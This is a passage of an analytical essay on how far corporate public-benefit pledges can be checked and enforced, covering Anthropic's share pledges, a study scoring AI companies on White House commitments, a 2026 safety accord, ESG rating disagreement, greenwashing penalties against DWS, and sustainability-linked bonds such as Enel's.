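### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That total combines the fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their holdings, and a programme in which the company matches employees' donations.

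The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, or about 1.35 billion shares, which is about 8% of the company on the share count above. The fund's 5% brings the total to about 13%. Employees' donations and the company's match would have to supply the remaining 7%, worth almost $100 billion at the offer price.

| Part of the 20% | Approximate share of the company | How firm it is |
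|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | Anthropic owns the fund and has set no payout date |
| Founders' pledges | 8% | Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable" |
| Employees' donations and the company's match | 7% | Firm only for shares that a charity already holds |

A founder who gave nothing would break a public promise but not a contract. If all seven founders kept their pledges, they would still have about $28 billion between them at the offer price, an average of $4 billion each, so giving need not cause anyone hardship. The pledges' weakness is that they have no deadline. A founder could go on intending to give until death, and nobody could say before then that the pledge had failed.

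The public listing makes the founders' giving somewhat easier to track. US securities rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to disclose gifts of their shares within two business days. This covers Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, but perhaps not every founder. Disclosure doesn't show that a gift has been paid out, because the shares may sit for years in a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account from which the donor recommends grants over time).

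Employees' donations are harder for outsiders to see. An employee who has transferred shares to a charity cannot take them back, but one who has only signed up to give later may change her mind or leave the company. The 20% figure counts both together with the founders' intentions and the company's own subsidiary. Anthropic could make the claim testable by publishing each year the number of shares that have permanently left the control of the company, its founders and its staff. It should also confirm that its match for employees does not come out of the fund, because that would count the same shares twice.

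### How much flexibility the fund needs

Anthropic argues for flexibility because little is known about AI's effects on work. It says the pace of progress may call for bolder approaches than its existing $200 million commitment, and that an LLC can move between forms of giving more easily than a 501(c)(3), the usual American form of tax-exempt charity. This is reasonable. A charity might struggle to justify cash payments to laid-off programmers who are not poor, and if a fund committed all its money to retraining in 2026, the jobs people retrained for might be gone by 2028.

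The company also usefully separates the fund from its safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, which it keeps inside the business because it says they have "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. A discount can win a customer, so a company with no public-benefit mission might have given one to some of those 25,000 nonprofits too. The fund is meant for work that would not pay for itself, so its spending is better evidence of additional benefit, provided the money doesn't return to the company through purchases such as Claude subscriptions.

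Critics told Gamboa that AI companies use such pledges to win goodwill from a public worried about the technology. A pledge made for that reason could still do a great deal of good, so the motive matters less than whether the money arrives. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, made the more basic objection that the wealth "belongs to the public in the first place" and that, without tax reform, nothing guarantees that even a PBC will act in the public interest. On her view, a larger or better-defined fund would still leave Anthropic deciding what the public gets.

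Leaving every term to the company is a problem even if one doesn't accept DeVaan's view of ownership. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development in February 2026, and The Next Web reported that November that critics were citing the change against it. The company may have good reasons to revise its plans for the fund too. But its argument for flexibility concerns who should receive the money and in what form, and doesn't justify an open baseline, optional additions or freedom to pay out nothing. Anthropic could promise to give away at least 3% of the fund's value each year from 2028, about $2.2 billion at the November price, and still decide every January whether to spend the money on clinics, retraining or cash payments.

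## Scoring sixteen AI companies on their White House commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic choose how to measure their own missions, but both have also made promises that outsiders have measured. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. Four researchers later turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies.

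### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is three pages long. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They agreed to protect unreleased models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognize AI-generated images and audio, to report what their models can and can't do, and to research AI's risks to society.

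The eighth commitment is a public-benefit pledge. The companies promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats. They also promised to support AI training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

This pledge has no unit, minimum or deadline. A company could meet its promise to "support" research by donating one account or a billion dollars. Cancer detection and cyber defence are also profitable markets, so a company could cite its ordinary sales as evidence that it kept the pledge. All eight commitments last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened.

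### From loose wording to 30 questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took their questions, which they call indicators, from the wording of the commitments and wrote criteria for a "yes". For example, the seventh commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams". A company earned the point for this only if its documents named such a team and indicated that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

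The researchers accepted as evidence only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search engine, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had scored by coin toss. All four then resolved the remaining cases through discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which suggests that honest readers of the original promises would often have been unable to agree on whether a company had kept them.

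A company's total score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfies. OpenAI satisfied 25, or 83%. Every indicator counts equally, so the commitment on public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects the total more than twice as much as the commitment on society's greatest challenges, which has three.

Wang and colleagues describe no stage at which companies could see or contest draft scores. They argue that companies already "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". But they released every score with a written justification, so a company can point to the exact decision it disputes.

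### The results

The average total score was 53%. OpenAI came first, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
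| 5. Label AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The high score for labelling is misleading. Half of the companies received full marks by default because they make no models that generate images or audio.

The data-analysis company Palantir also received full marks for protecting model weights because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Seven of its 14 points came from questions that did not apply to it. It scored 30% on the other 23 questions, compared with its official score of 47%.

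The study's best-known finding, on protecting model weights, also varies with how Palantir is counted. The abstract counts it as a zero and gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed tables show 23% and ten companies. On either count, most companies had published nothing specific about how they guard their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest among the developers, with two of the three points each.

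Changing the weighting has a modest effect on the results. If each commitment counts equally, instead of each indicator, the average score falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic still score highest.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of that 33-percentage-point gap comes from the rubric, because membership could earn a company two points for sharing information, which is worth about seven percentage points.

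### How OpenAI scored on society's greatest challenges

The 16 companies earned 17 of the 48 points available for the public-benefit pledge. Six companies earned two points, five earned one, and five, including Anthropic, earned none. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Support research and development on society's greatest challenges | Yes: it works with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment | No: the researchers found no evidence |
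| Support training for students and workers | Yes: it offers schoolteachers a free AI course with Common Sense Media | No: its courses on using Claude do not specifically target students or workers |
| Help citizens understand AI | No: its $2 million fund with Microsoft covers AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact | No: it asked 1,000 Americans for their views on rules for an AI system, but did not teach them about AI |

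OpenAI therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. To earn the first point, a company must have a project driven by public benefit rather than commercial gain. Amazon did not earn it because it sells its services to drug developers. Palantir did, for a partnership in which an energy company uses Palantir's software, though this sounds much like an ordinary customer relationship. A scorer who sees only company announcements will find it hard to distinguish public-benefit projects from commercial ones.

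The second point requires training that is open to all students and workers. OpenAI's course was for teachers, so a stricter scorer might have withheld that point, while a more lenient one might have awarded the third point for the $2 million fund. OpenAI could therefore have scored one, two or three points on this commitment for the same actions.

None of the indicators measures outcomes for people. OpenAI earned its first point without having to show how many cancer patients had started treatment sooner. Adobe earned its training point for an initiative meant to reach 30 million learners by 2030, and Amazon for free courses meant to reach 2 million people by 2025. The rubric did not require either company to report how many people it had trained, so a company could get credit for keeping its White House commitment by announcing another pledge.

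### Silence, breach and publicity

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without saying so, or described what it did too vaguely. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have complied without publishing evidence, and that companies promised to publish something only in the sixth commitment. They still consider disclosure a fair test, because the companies made the promises in public and one stated aim was to earn public trust.

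Companies have an obvious reason to be secretive about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The researchers see less excuse for silence on the eighth commitment, which concerns society's greatest challenges. I would go further and treat that silence as fairly good evidence of inactivity, because a company with a serious cancer programme has a strong commercial reason to advertise it.

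The rubric can also miss an obvious breach. Companies received credit for helpful steps even if they did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this case and question whether commitments as broad as "protecting children" mean much.

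The researchers also refined their criteria while scoring, more than a year after most of the companies had signed. OpenAI could not have known in 2023 that a fund for public understanding would have to cover four separate topics. The commitments contained no criteria, though, so anyone judging them had to supply some. Publishing the rubric makes a second round fairer, because companies would know the criteria in advance, but it also makes the score easier to game.

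Anthropic missed a point because its security policy described access controls without specifying that they covered model weights. One more sentence in that policy might have raised its total from 80% to 83%, level with OpenAI, without making the weights any safer. The sentence would still have some value because, if it were false, a whistleblower or investigator could later expose that.

New programmes can also raise a score. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that includes vaccine research, and a project to bring AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries. These programmes would probably earn two of the three points for the commitment on society's greatest challenges and raise Anthropic's 2024 total to 87%. Much smaller programmes would earn the same two points.

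A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but selling the models already gave them good reason to. Measuring the commitments' effect would require knowing what each company did before it signed.

### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They would also tailor commitments to each company's role, so that a firm that builds no models does not promise to guard model weights. In 2024, the White House had already given Meta and Microsoft different obligations in a set of commitments on image-based sexual abuse.

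The researchers' third recommendation is public verification. Six months after signing, companies could publish a report listing what they did for each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. The researchers praise an earlier Anthropic web page that matched the company's actions to its promises, but they don't treat such a page as proof. They disagreed with some of the accounts of compliance that several companies had published. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

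These changes would make a broken promise easier to see. They would not attach a penalty to it.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

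The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies, and now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The first two columns below follow Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team; an existing one might count |
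| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company made an announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Almost nothing, because a company can "aim" to hold a meeting that never happens |

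The dates make silence more informative than it was under the 2023 commitments, when a company could always answer questions by saying its work was continuing. If a reporter asks Meta on 1 January who its auditor is, that answer would amount to admitting it had missed the deadline. Meta could still refuse to answer, because only the roadmap has to be announced.

Hiring an auditor is also only an input. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive no findings for years. It would be useful to add a date by which each auditor must publish at least a summary of what it examined and found.

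The government may add a verifier or a penalty later. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding regulation. But the accord covers controls, audits and board oversight, so even a binding version would not replace the 2023 pledge on society's greatest challenges.

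None of the accord's deadlines had passed by 6 December 2026, so compliance could not yet be scored. Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, where their total scores ranged from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. The roadmaps due on 31 December will be the accord's first publicly checkable test.

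## Why sustainability ratings disagree, and when false claims are punished

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are scores that private firms give companies for things like carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. Investors buy them to help decide which companies to count as responsible. The raters score thousands of companies in roughly the way Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI developers. Because several raters score the same companies, researchers can measure how often those raters agree.

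### How far the raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings that six prominent raters gave to the 924 companies all six had scored. The raters were KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

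A company could be in Sustainalytics' top 10% and still score below average with another rater. Of the six raters, Sustainalytics agreed most with the others, so this comparison understates the disagreement.

Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues point out that the agencies are all estimating the chance that a borrower will default. Default is also a good failure condition because it either happens or doesn't, and an agency that keeps getting it wrong will look foolish. ESG raters have no comparable event to check their scores against.

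### Where the disagreement comes from

Two raters can differ in scope (which topics they cover), in measurement (how they judge a topic they both cover) and in weight (how much each topic counts). Suppose two companies have these scores out of ten:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 6 | 7 |
| Treatment of workers, judged by staff turnover | 9 | 5 |
| Treatment of workers, judged by court cases | 3 | 8 |
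| Lobbying | 2 | 8 |

One rater scores companies on emissions and treatment of workers, measures treatment of workers by turnover, and gives the two equal weight. A second rater could reverse the companies' ranking by changing any one of these choices.

| Rater's method | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Different measurement: court cases replace turnover | 4.5 | 7.5 |
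| Different scope: lobbying added, all three topics equal | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Different weight: emissions count for 90% | 6.3 | 6.8 |

None of these raters has made a mistake, and each company can truthfully advertise that it came first. In this example, Company B moves ahead only when emissions get more than 80% of the weight, which is an extreme change.

To find out which differences matter in practice, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated how heavily the rater weighted that category. Then they compared the raters in pairs. When a difference came from categories that only one of the two used, they attributed it to scope. For the shared categories, they applied the same weights to both raters and attributed the remaining gap to measurement. They attributed the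 rest of the difference to weight.

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. By a second method of calculating these shares, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

Some of the differences in measurement are hard to excuse. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the raters' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored well with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect: a rater that scored a company highly in one category was likely to score it highly in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

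Even if raters agreed on weights, they would still disagree about most companies. Agreeing on a list of topics would reduce disagreement more, but they would also need a written rule for measuring each topic. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nevertheless oppose standardizing the ratings themselves, because that would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They also find that the scores are noisy but contain some real information. For AI developers, these problems are a reason to prefer a few separately defined figures to one overall "public benefit score", which would hide its makers' choices about scope and measurement.

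### Whether a stated purpose predicts conduct

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 executives who first signed it promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Like most AI pledges, the statement had no metric or deadline.

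Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked the signatories' conduct against public records. They compared 141 listed companies that had signed with 3,961 that had not, weighting the second group to resemble the first in size, profitability and other financial characteristics. They measured conduct in the year before the statement and the year after it, using a database of federal penalties above $5,000.

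Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. These differences are large, given that about 54% of the weighted sample had a violation of any kind. The signatories did not improve relative to the other companies after signing, and the results held when the researchers used two years of data on each side of signing.

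The study is limited because regulators may inspect famous companies more often, and matching on financial characteristics would not fully remove that problem. One or two years is also a short time to change a large company, and the pandemic disrupted both years. But the executives had not treated the statement as a major change of direction. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita showing that almost none of them asked their boards for approval before signing.

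In the main reply, *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) argue that the statement's function is to tell investors what an executive believes, so critics who complain that nobody can enforce it misunderstand it. An executive who signs the statement and then acts against it risks public shaming. Insincere executives are more likely to act against it, so signing is riskier for them, and a signature is therefore some evidence of sincerity.

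Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher Refinitiv ratings in most of the areas the statement covers, and their ratings for treatment of employees and communities later improved. Their share prices rose by 0.5% to 0.7% more than other companies' when the statement came out. Dammann and Lawrence give this result little weight because gaps at least as large occurred on 9% of the other trading days that year.

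Both pairs of researchers found that signatories had better ESG ratings, so they disagree mainly about what the ratings show. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had found earlier that ESG ratings rise with the amount a company discloses and are unrelated to its record of violations or its emissions. Dammann and Lawrence consider the dispute irrelevant to their argument, since investors who care about ratings benefit from being able to predict them. That is a fair answer about what investors can learn from a signature, but it doesn't show whether workers are better off.

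The Russian exits are better evidence, because a company can't easily fake closing a business. But the effect was small, and companies with well-known brands may have left to protect their reputations. The signalling argument also works only if somebody notices when a signatory breaks its word, and the press overlooked nearly all the missed emissions targets that Lu and colleagues found.

Rajgopal concludes in a Columbia Business School article that until someone can enforce such commitments, the best remaining option is pressure from customers. He cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour, but notes that customers can act only on information they can get.

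### When a claim becomes punishable

American courts dismiss many lawsuits over corporate boasts because they consider them puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of the health insurer Cigna over the company's general statements about integrity and compliance. Courts would probably treat a promise to "deliver value" to everyone the same way.

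A specific false statement is riskier than a vague one. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud generally must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misstated a fact that mattered to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can penalize an investment adviser for some misleading statements that were merely careless.

Promises about the future get more protection than statements about the present. A company that sincerely intends to train 10 million people but trains only 6 million has missed its target, but it didn't lie in setting it. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. This protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, which may help explain why Anthropic's filing described its founders' pledges as revocable.

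### The DWS case

DWS is a German asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. In 2019 its American arm paid an investment magazine to run an interview titled "When ESG is in your DNA". In it, a senior manager said that "every" DWS investment team used the firm's ESG software to make investment decisions. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published interview still said "every". DWS had also published a policy that required its analysts to consider important ESG risks.

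According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), DWS had no reliable way of knowing whether its staff followed the policy. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of it. In 2018 and 2019, one employee in Frankfurt made occasional checks. DWS reviewed a sample of research notes from 2020 and found that only about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds and similar investments mentioned ESG criteria. DWS left both the policy and the interview online.

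The SEC fined DWS $19 million for these failures, and DWS neither admitted nor denied the findings. DWS also agreed to pay $6 million over its controls against money laundering, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). Earlier ESG penalties were much smaller, including $1.5 million for BNY and $4 million for Goldman Sachs's asset manager, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon. But $19 million was only about 0.03% of the $70 billion that DWS's American arm managed in mutual funds and retail accounts, excluding its dedicated ESG funds. The penalty went to the US Treasury, so the clients who had read the claims received none of it.

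DWS argued in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* that the SEC had found only that the firm lacked consistent records showing that its staff considered ESG factors, not that they ignored them. This is accurate, since an analyst could consider a factor without writing it down. But it is a weak defence of the word "every", because a company that keeps no records of what its staff do has no basis for a claim about all of its staff.

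In April 2025, prosecutors in Frankfurt fined DWS another €25 million, or about $27 million. They examined the period from around mid-2020 to the end of January 2023, according to Private Banker International. They objected to claims much less specific than the one about every investment team. DWS had called itself a "leader" in ESG and had said that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA", which the prosecutors said "did not correspond to reality" (AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025)). DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

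An American court might well have treated "leader" and "DNA" as puffery. The German fine shows that vague language does not always protect a company, at least when the company sells financial products and investigators can compare its claims with how it operates. But DWS settled at once, so no court decided how vague a claim must be to escape punishment. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the prosecutors alleged only negligence.

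The authorities had help from an insider, which outsiders rarely get. ESG Dive traces both countries' investigations to Desiree Fixler, DWS's former sustainability chief, who said publicly in 2021 that the firm had exaggerated its ESG credentials and had fired her for objecting. German police and regulators raided the company's offices in 2022. According to IPE (2025), prosecutors suspected at the time that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of its investments, contrary to its funds' prospectuses. The German fine came almost four years after Fixler's disclosure. DWS had already set aside the money, so the fine did not affect its results for that quarter.

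### Europe's ban on vague green claims

The European Union has started to prohibit environmental claims for being vague. Since 27 September 2026, companies may not make generic environmental claims to consumers, such as "eco-friendly" or "green", unless they can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance, for example by qualifying for the EU's official Ecolabel. The ban is part of the same directive that requires a verified plan behind claims about future environmental performance.

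A company can also avoid the ban by giving specifics in the same place as the claim, though the specifics must still be true. In the directive's example, "climate-friendly packaging" is a generic claim, while a statement that all the energy used to produce the packaging comes from renewable sources is a specific one.

The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to support their explicit environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an independent verifier check them before publication. Negotiations stalled in June 2025, when the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. The ban on generic claims therefore took effect without a general requirement to have specific claims checked in advance.

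### Why companies may say less

Outside rules of this kind, precise claims usually carry more legal risk than vague ones. Suppose an AI developer announces that it gave free accounts to 100,000 pupils last year, but its records support only 70,000. Its statement is false, perhaps only because of bad bookkeeping. A competitor that gave away no accounts but declared itself "committed to AI for every learner" would face less legal risk, because nobody could disprove its claim.

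The European ban reduces the advantage of vague environmental claims, but companies can still respond by saying nothing. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 large companies and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them, a practice now called "greenhushing". South Pole sells climate services and has an interest in companies publicizing their targets, and a survey of this kind cannot separate fear of lawsuits from fear of critics or political attacks. Still, the result suggests that many companies with climate targets see publicizing them as a risk.

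A company that keeps quiet about its emissions target may still cut its emissions, but outsiders can't compare the result with the target, and the company can abandon the target without their knowing. Penalties for false claims don't apply to a company that makes no claim. A duty to report can prevent this secrecy if it specifies which figures to report and attaches a consequence to leaving them out. Minnesota's filing rule for benefit corporations has such a consequence but lets the company choose the figures.

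## Bonds that cost more when a target is missed

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond promises its lenders to reach a stated target by a stated date and to pay them more interest if it doesn't. The penalty is part of the loan contract, so it doesn't depend on a regulator deciding to act. The company can spend the money however it likes. Enel, an Italian electricity company, sold the first of these bonds in 2019, and total sales had passed $200 billion by mid-2023, according to *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Lefournier, 2023).

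### The terms of one bond

In June 2021, Enel (2021) announced a €1 billion bond, repayable in June 2027, with an interest rate of 0%. Investors paid slightly less than face value for it, so they would earn about 0.18% a year.

| Part of the contract | What Enel agreed |
|---|---|
| Metric | Grams of greenhouse gas that Enel emits directly for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generates |
| Target | 148 grams or less |
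| Test date | 31 December 2023 |
| Verifier | An outside expert, who reports on the figure and on Enel's method of measuring it |
| Penalty | The interest rate rises by 0.25 percentage points, starting with the first interest period after the expert's report |

Anyone with the verified figure can tell whether Enel met its target. But the general terms for its first such bonds, set out in Enel's *Supplement No. 2 dated 8 October 2019 to the Base Prospectus* (2019), protected the company, though later bonds may differ. The rate could rise only once, so missing by 50 grams would cost no more than missing by one. A miss did not count as a default, so lenders could not demand their money back. Certain events excused a missed emissions target altogether. Enel also defined the metric itself, and the verifier confirmed the figure using that definition.

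A bond does stop the company from changing the target on its own. In its *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* for 2022, Enel planned for 85% of its generating capacity to be renewable by 2030. A year later, it had lowered the goal to 80%. Enel was free to do this because none of its bonds depended on the 85% figure, but the 148-gram target stayed the same.

### Enel's missed target

Enel emitted 160 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023, according to its *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024). That was 30% less than the 229 grams it emitted in 2022, but 8% above the target.

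The company blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To save gas, Italy required Enel's coal plants to produce as much as they could until the end of September 2023, and Spain delayed the closure of another coal plant. Enel wrote that without the crisis it would have ended "well below" 148 grams. That may be true, but Enel's sale of its Russian business also seems to have lowered the figure. In October 2023, Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reported that AFII, a bond research institute, had linked the fall in the first half of the year to the sale. Selling a power station can lower the seller's figure even if the new owner burns just as much fuel.

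Enel accepted the penalty on ten bonds, five in euros totaling €5.75 billion and five in dollars totaling $4.75 billion. The extra 0.25% interest comes to €14.4 million plus $11.9 million a year, or about €25 million at the exchange rate at the end of 2023. That is about 0.7% of the €3,438 million net income that Enel (2024) reported for 2023. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* put the extra interest at about €83 million over the bonds' remaining lives.

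The full cost was higher, because Enel had also linked loans to the target. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the interest rate on more than $26 billion of its debt depended on the 2023 result. Such loans are much less transparent than bonds, so outsiders cannot easily calculate how much they added to the cost.

Enel did little to publicize the miss. According to GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB*, it put the news in its 500-page sustainability report, without a separate statement, and declined an interview. But AFII had already warned of a miss based on half-year figures, and Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reported before the official result that the prices of the affected bonds seemed to reflect the higher interest. The press overlooked nearly all the missed targets that Lu and colleagues studied, but Enel's lenders had a reason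 to look up the figure because their interest payments depended on it. For a company of Enel's size, that scrutiny may matter more than €25 million a year in extra interest.

### Whether borrowers save more than they risk

Investors may accept lower interest on a sustainability-linked bond because they like its purpose, or because they might collect a penalty if the company misses its target. If the company saves more in interest than it pays in penalties, it can profit from making a promise it then breaks.

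*Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compares each sustainability-linked bond with an ordinary bond from the same company. An early draft used 102 pairs and found an average saving for the company of 0.292 percentage points a year and an average penalty of 0.266, according to *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022). By December 2022, Kölbel and Lambillon had reduced their estimate of the saving to 0.09 points and found that it was shrinking over time. They still concluded that the average saving exceeds the most a company could pay in penalties.

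A saving of 0.09 percentage points can exceed a penalty of 0.25 because the company saves from the first day and pays the penalty only after the test date. On a ten-year bond for €1 billion, the company saves €900,000 a year, or €9 million in total. If the test comes after seven years, missing the target costs €2.5 million in each of the last three years, or €7.5 million, and the company is still €1.5 million ahead. If the test comes after five years, missing the target costs €12.5 million and the company loses €3.5 million overall.

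The large change between drafts suggests that the estimated saving depends heavily on the sample and method. Lefournier argues that investors should and do price these bonds like the same company's ordinary ones, and that no choice of penalty or test date can significantly lower borrowing costs. If he is right, companies do not profit from breaking their promises, but they also have little financial reason to make them.

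Even a large saving leaves the company some incentive to meet the target, because by the test date it has already received most of the saving and a miss still costs the full penalty. The harm comes earlier, because the saving can attract companies that never intended to make much effort. Kölbel and Lambillon describe this as a "free lunch" for some borrowers.

### Late tests and early repayment

The total penalty on a bond depends partly on how long the bond has left to run when the higher interest rate starts. Enel raised €1.25 billion from each of two bonds with the same 148-gram target and penalty rate. The bond due in November 2025 had about one year of higher interest left to pay, worth roughly €3 million, while the one due in June 2030 had about six years left, worth almost €19 million.

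Ul Haq and Doumbia, economists at the World Bank Group, examined 208 sustainability-linked bonds issued up to the end of 2021 to see whether borrowers exploit such differences. Most of the bonds raise the interest rate after a miss, by an average of 0.31 percentage points. The average interest rate on the bonds was 2.61%, so an increase of that size would make borrowing just under 12% more expensive. About 60% of the bonds with only this kind of penalty use an increase of exactly 0.25 points, and they found no clear reason for that figure.

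A few of the bonds instead lower the rate if the company meets its target. On average, companies scheduled the test for these rewards about 36% of the way through the bond's life, and the test for penalties about 57% of the way through. Both choices favour the company. This comparison is weak because the sample has only 19 rewards against 229 penalties. The penalties alone provide better evidence, since each additional 0.25 percentage points of penalty went with a test date later by about 11% of the bond's life. On a ten-year bond, that removes about one year of penalty payments. Companies with high carbon dioxide emissions were also more likely to choose late test dates.

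A company can also avoid the penalty by repaying the bond early. About 65% of the bonds allowed early repayment, compared with 12% of ordinary corporate bonds. Most of these clauses are harmless, because the company can use them only in the last three months or must pay the lenders all the interest they would have earned. Ul Haq and Doumbia counted 40 bonds, or 19%, with a clause that could help a company avoid the penalty.

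Some contracts charge extra if the issuer repays early without having met the target, but the average charge was only 0.154% of the amount borrowed. On a €500 million bond, that is a one-time payment of €770,000, while the average penalty for missing the target would cost about €1.6 million every year. The aluminium manufacturer Constellium issued a bond with no such early repayment charge.

The bonds were too new in 2022 to show whether companies would use these clauses to avoid paying. The clauses were most common in bonds from companies with weak credit ratings, which often want the right to repay early for ordinary reasons, such as refinancing when rates fall. In *Making sustainability-linked bonds more impactful*, Ul Haq and Doumbia suggest that the industry's voluntary standards should cover these contract features too.

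### Whether the targets are hard to meet

The choice of target matters more than any other term of the bond, because a company that is certain to meet its target doesn't need a loophole. Feldhutter (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, warns that the bonds will not work as intended if companies choose easy targets.

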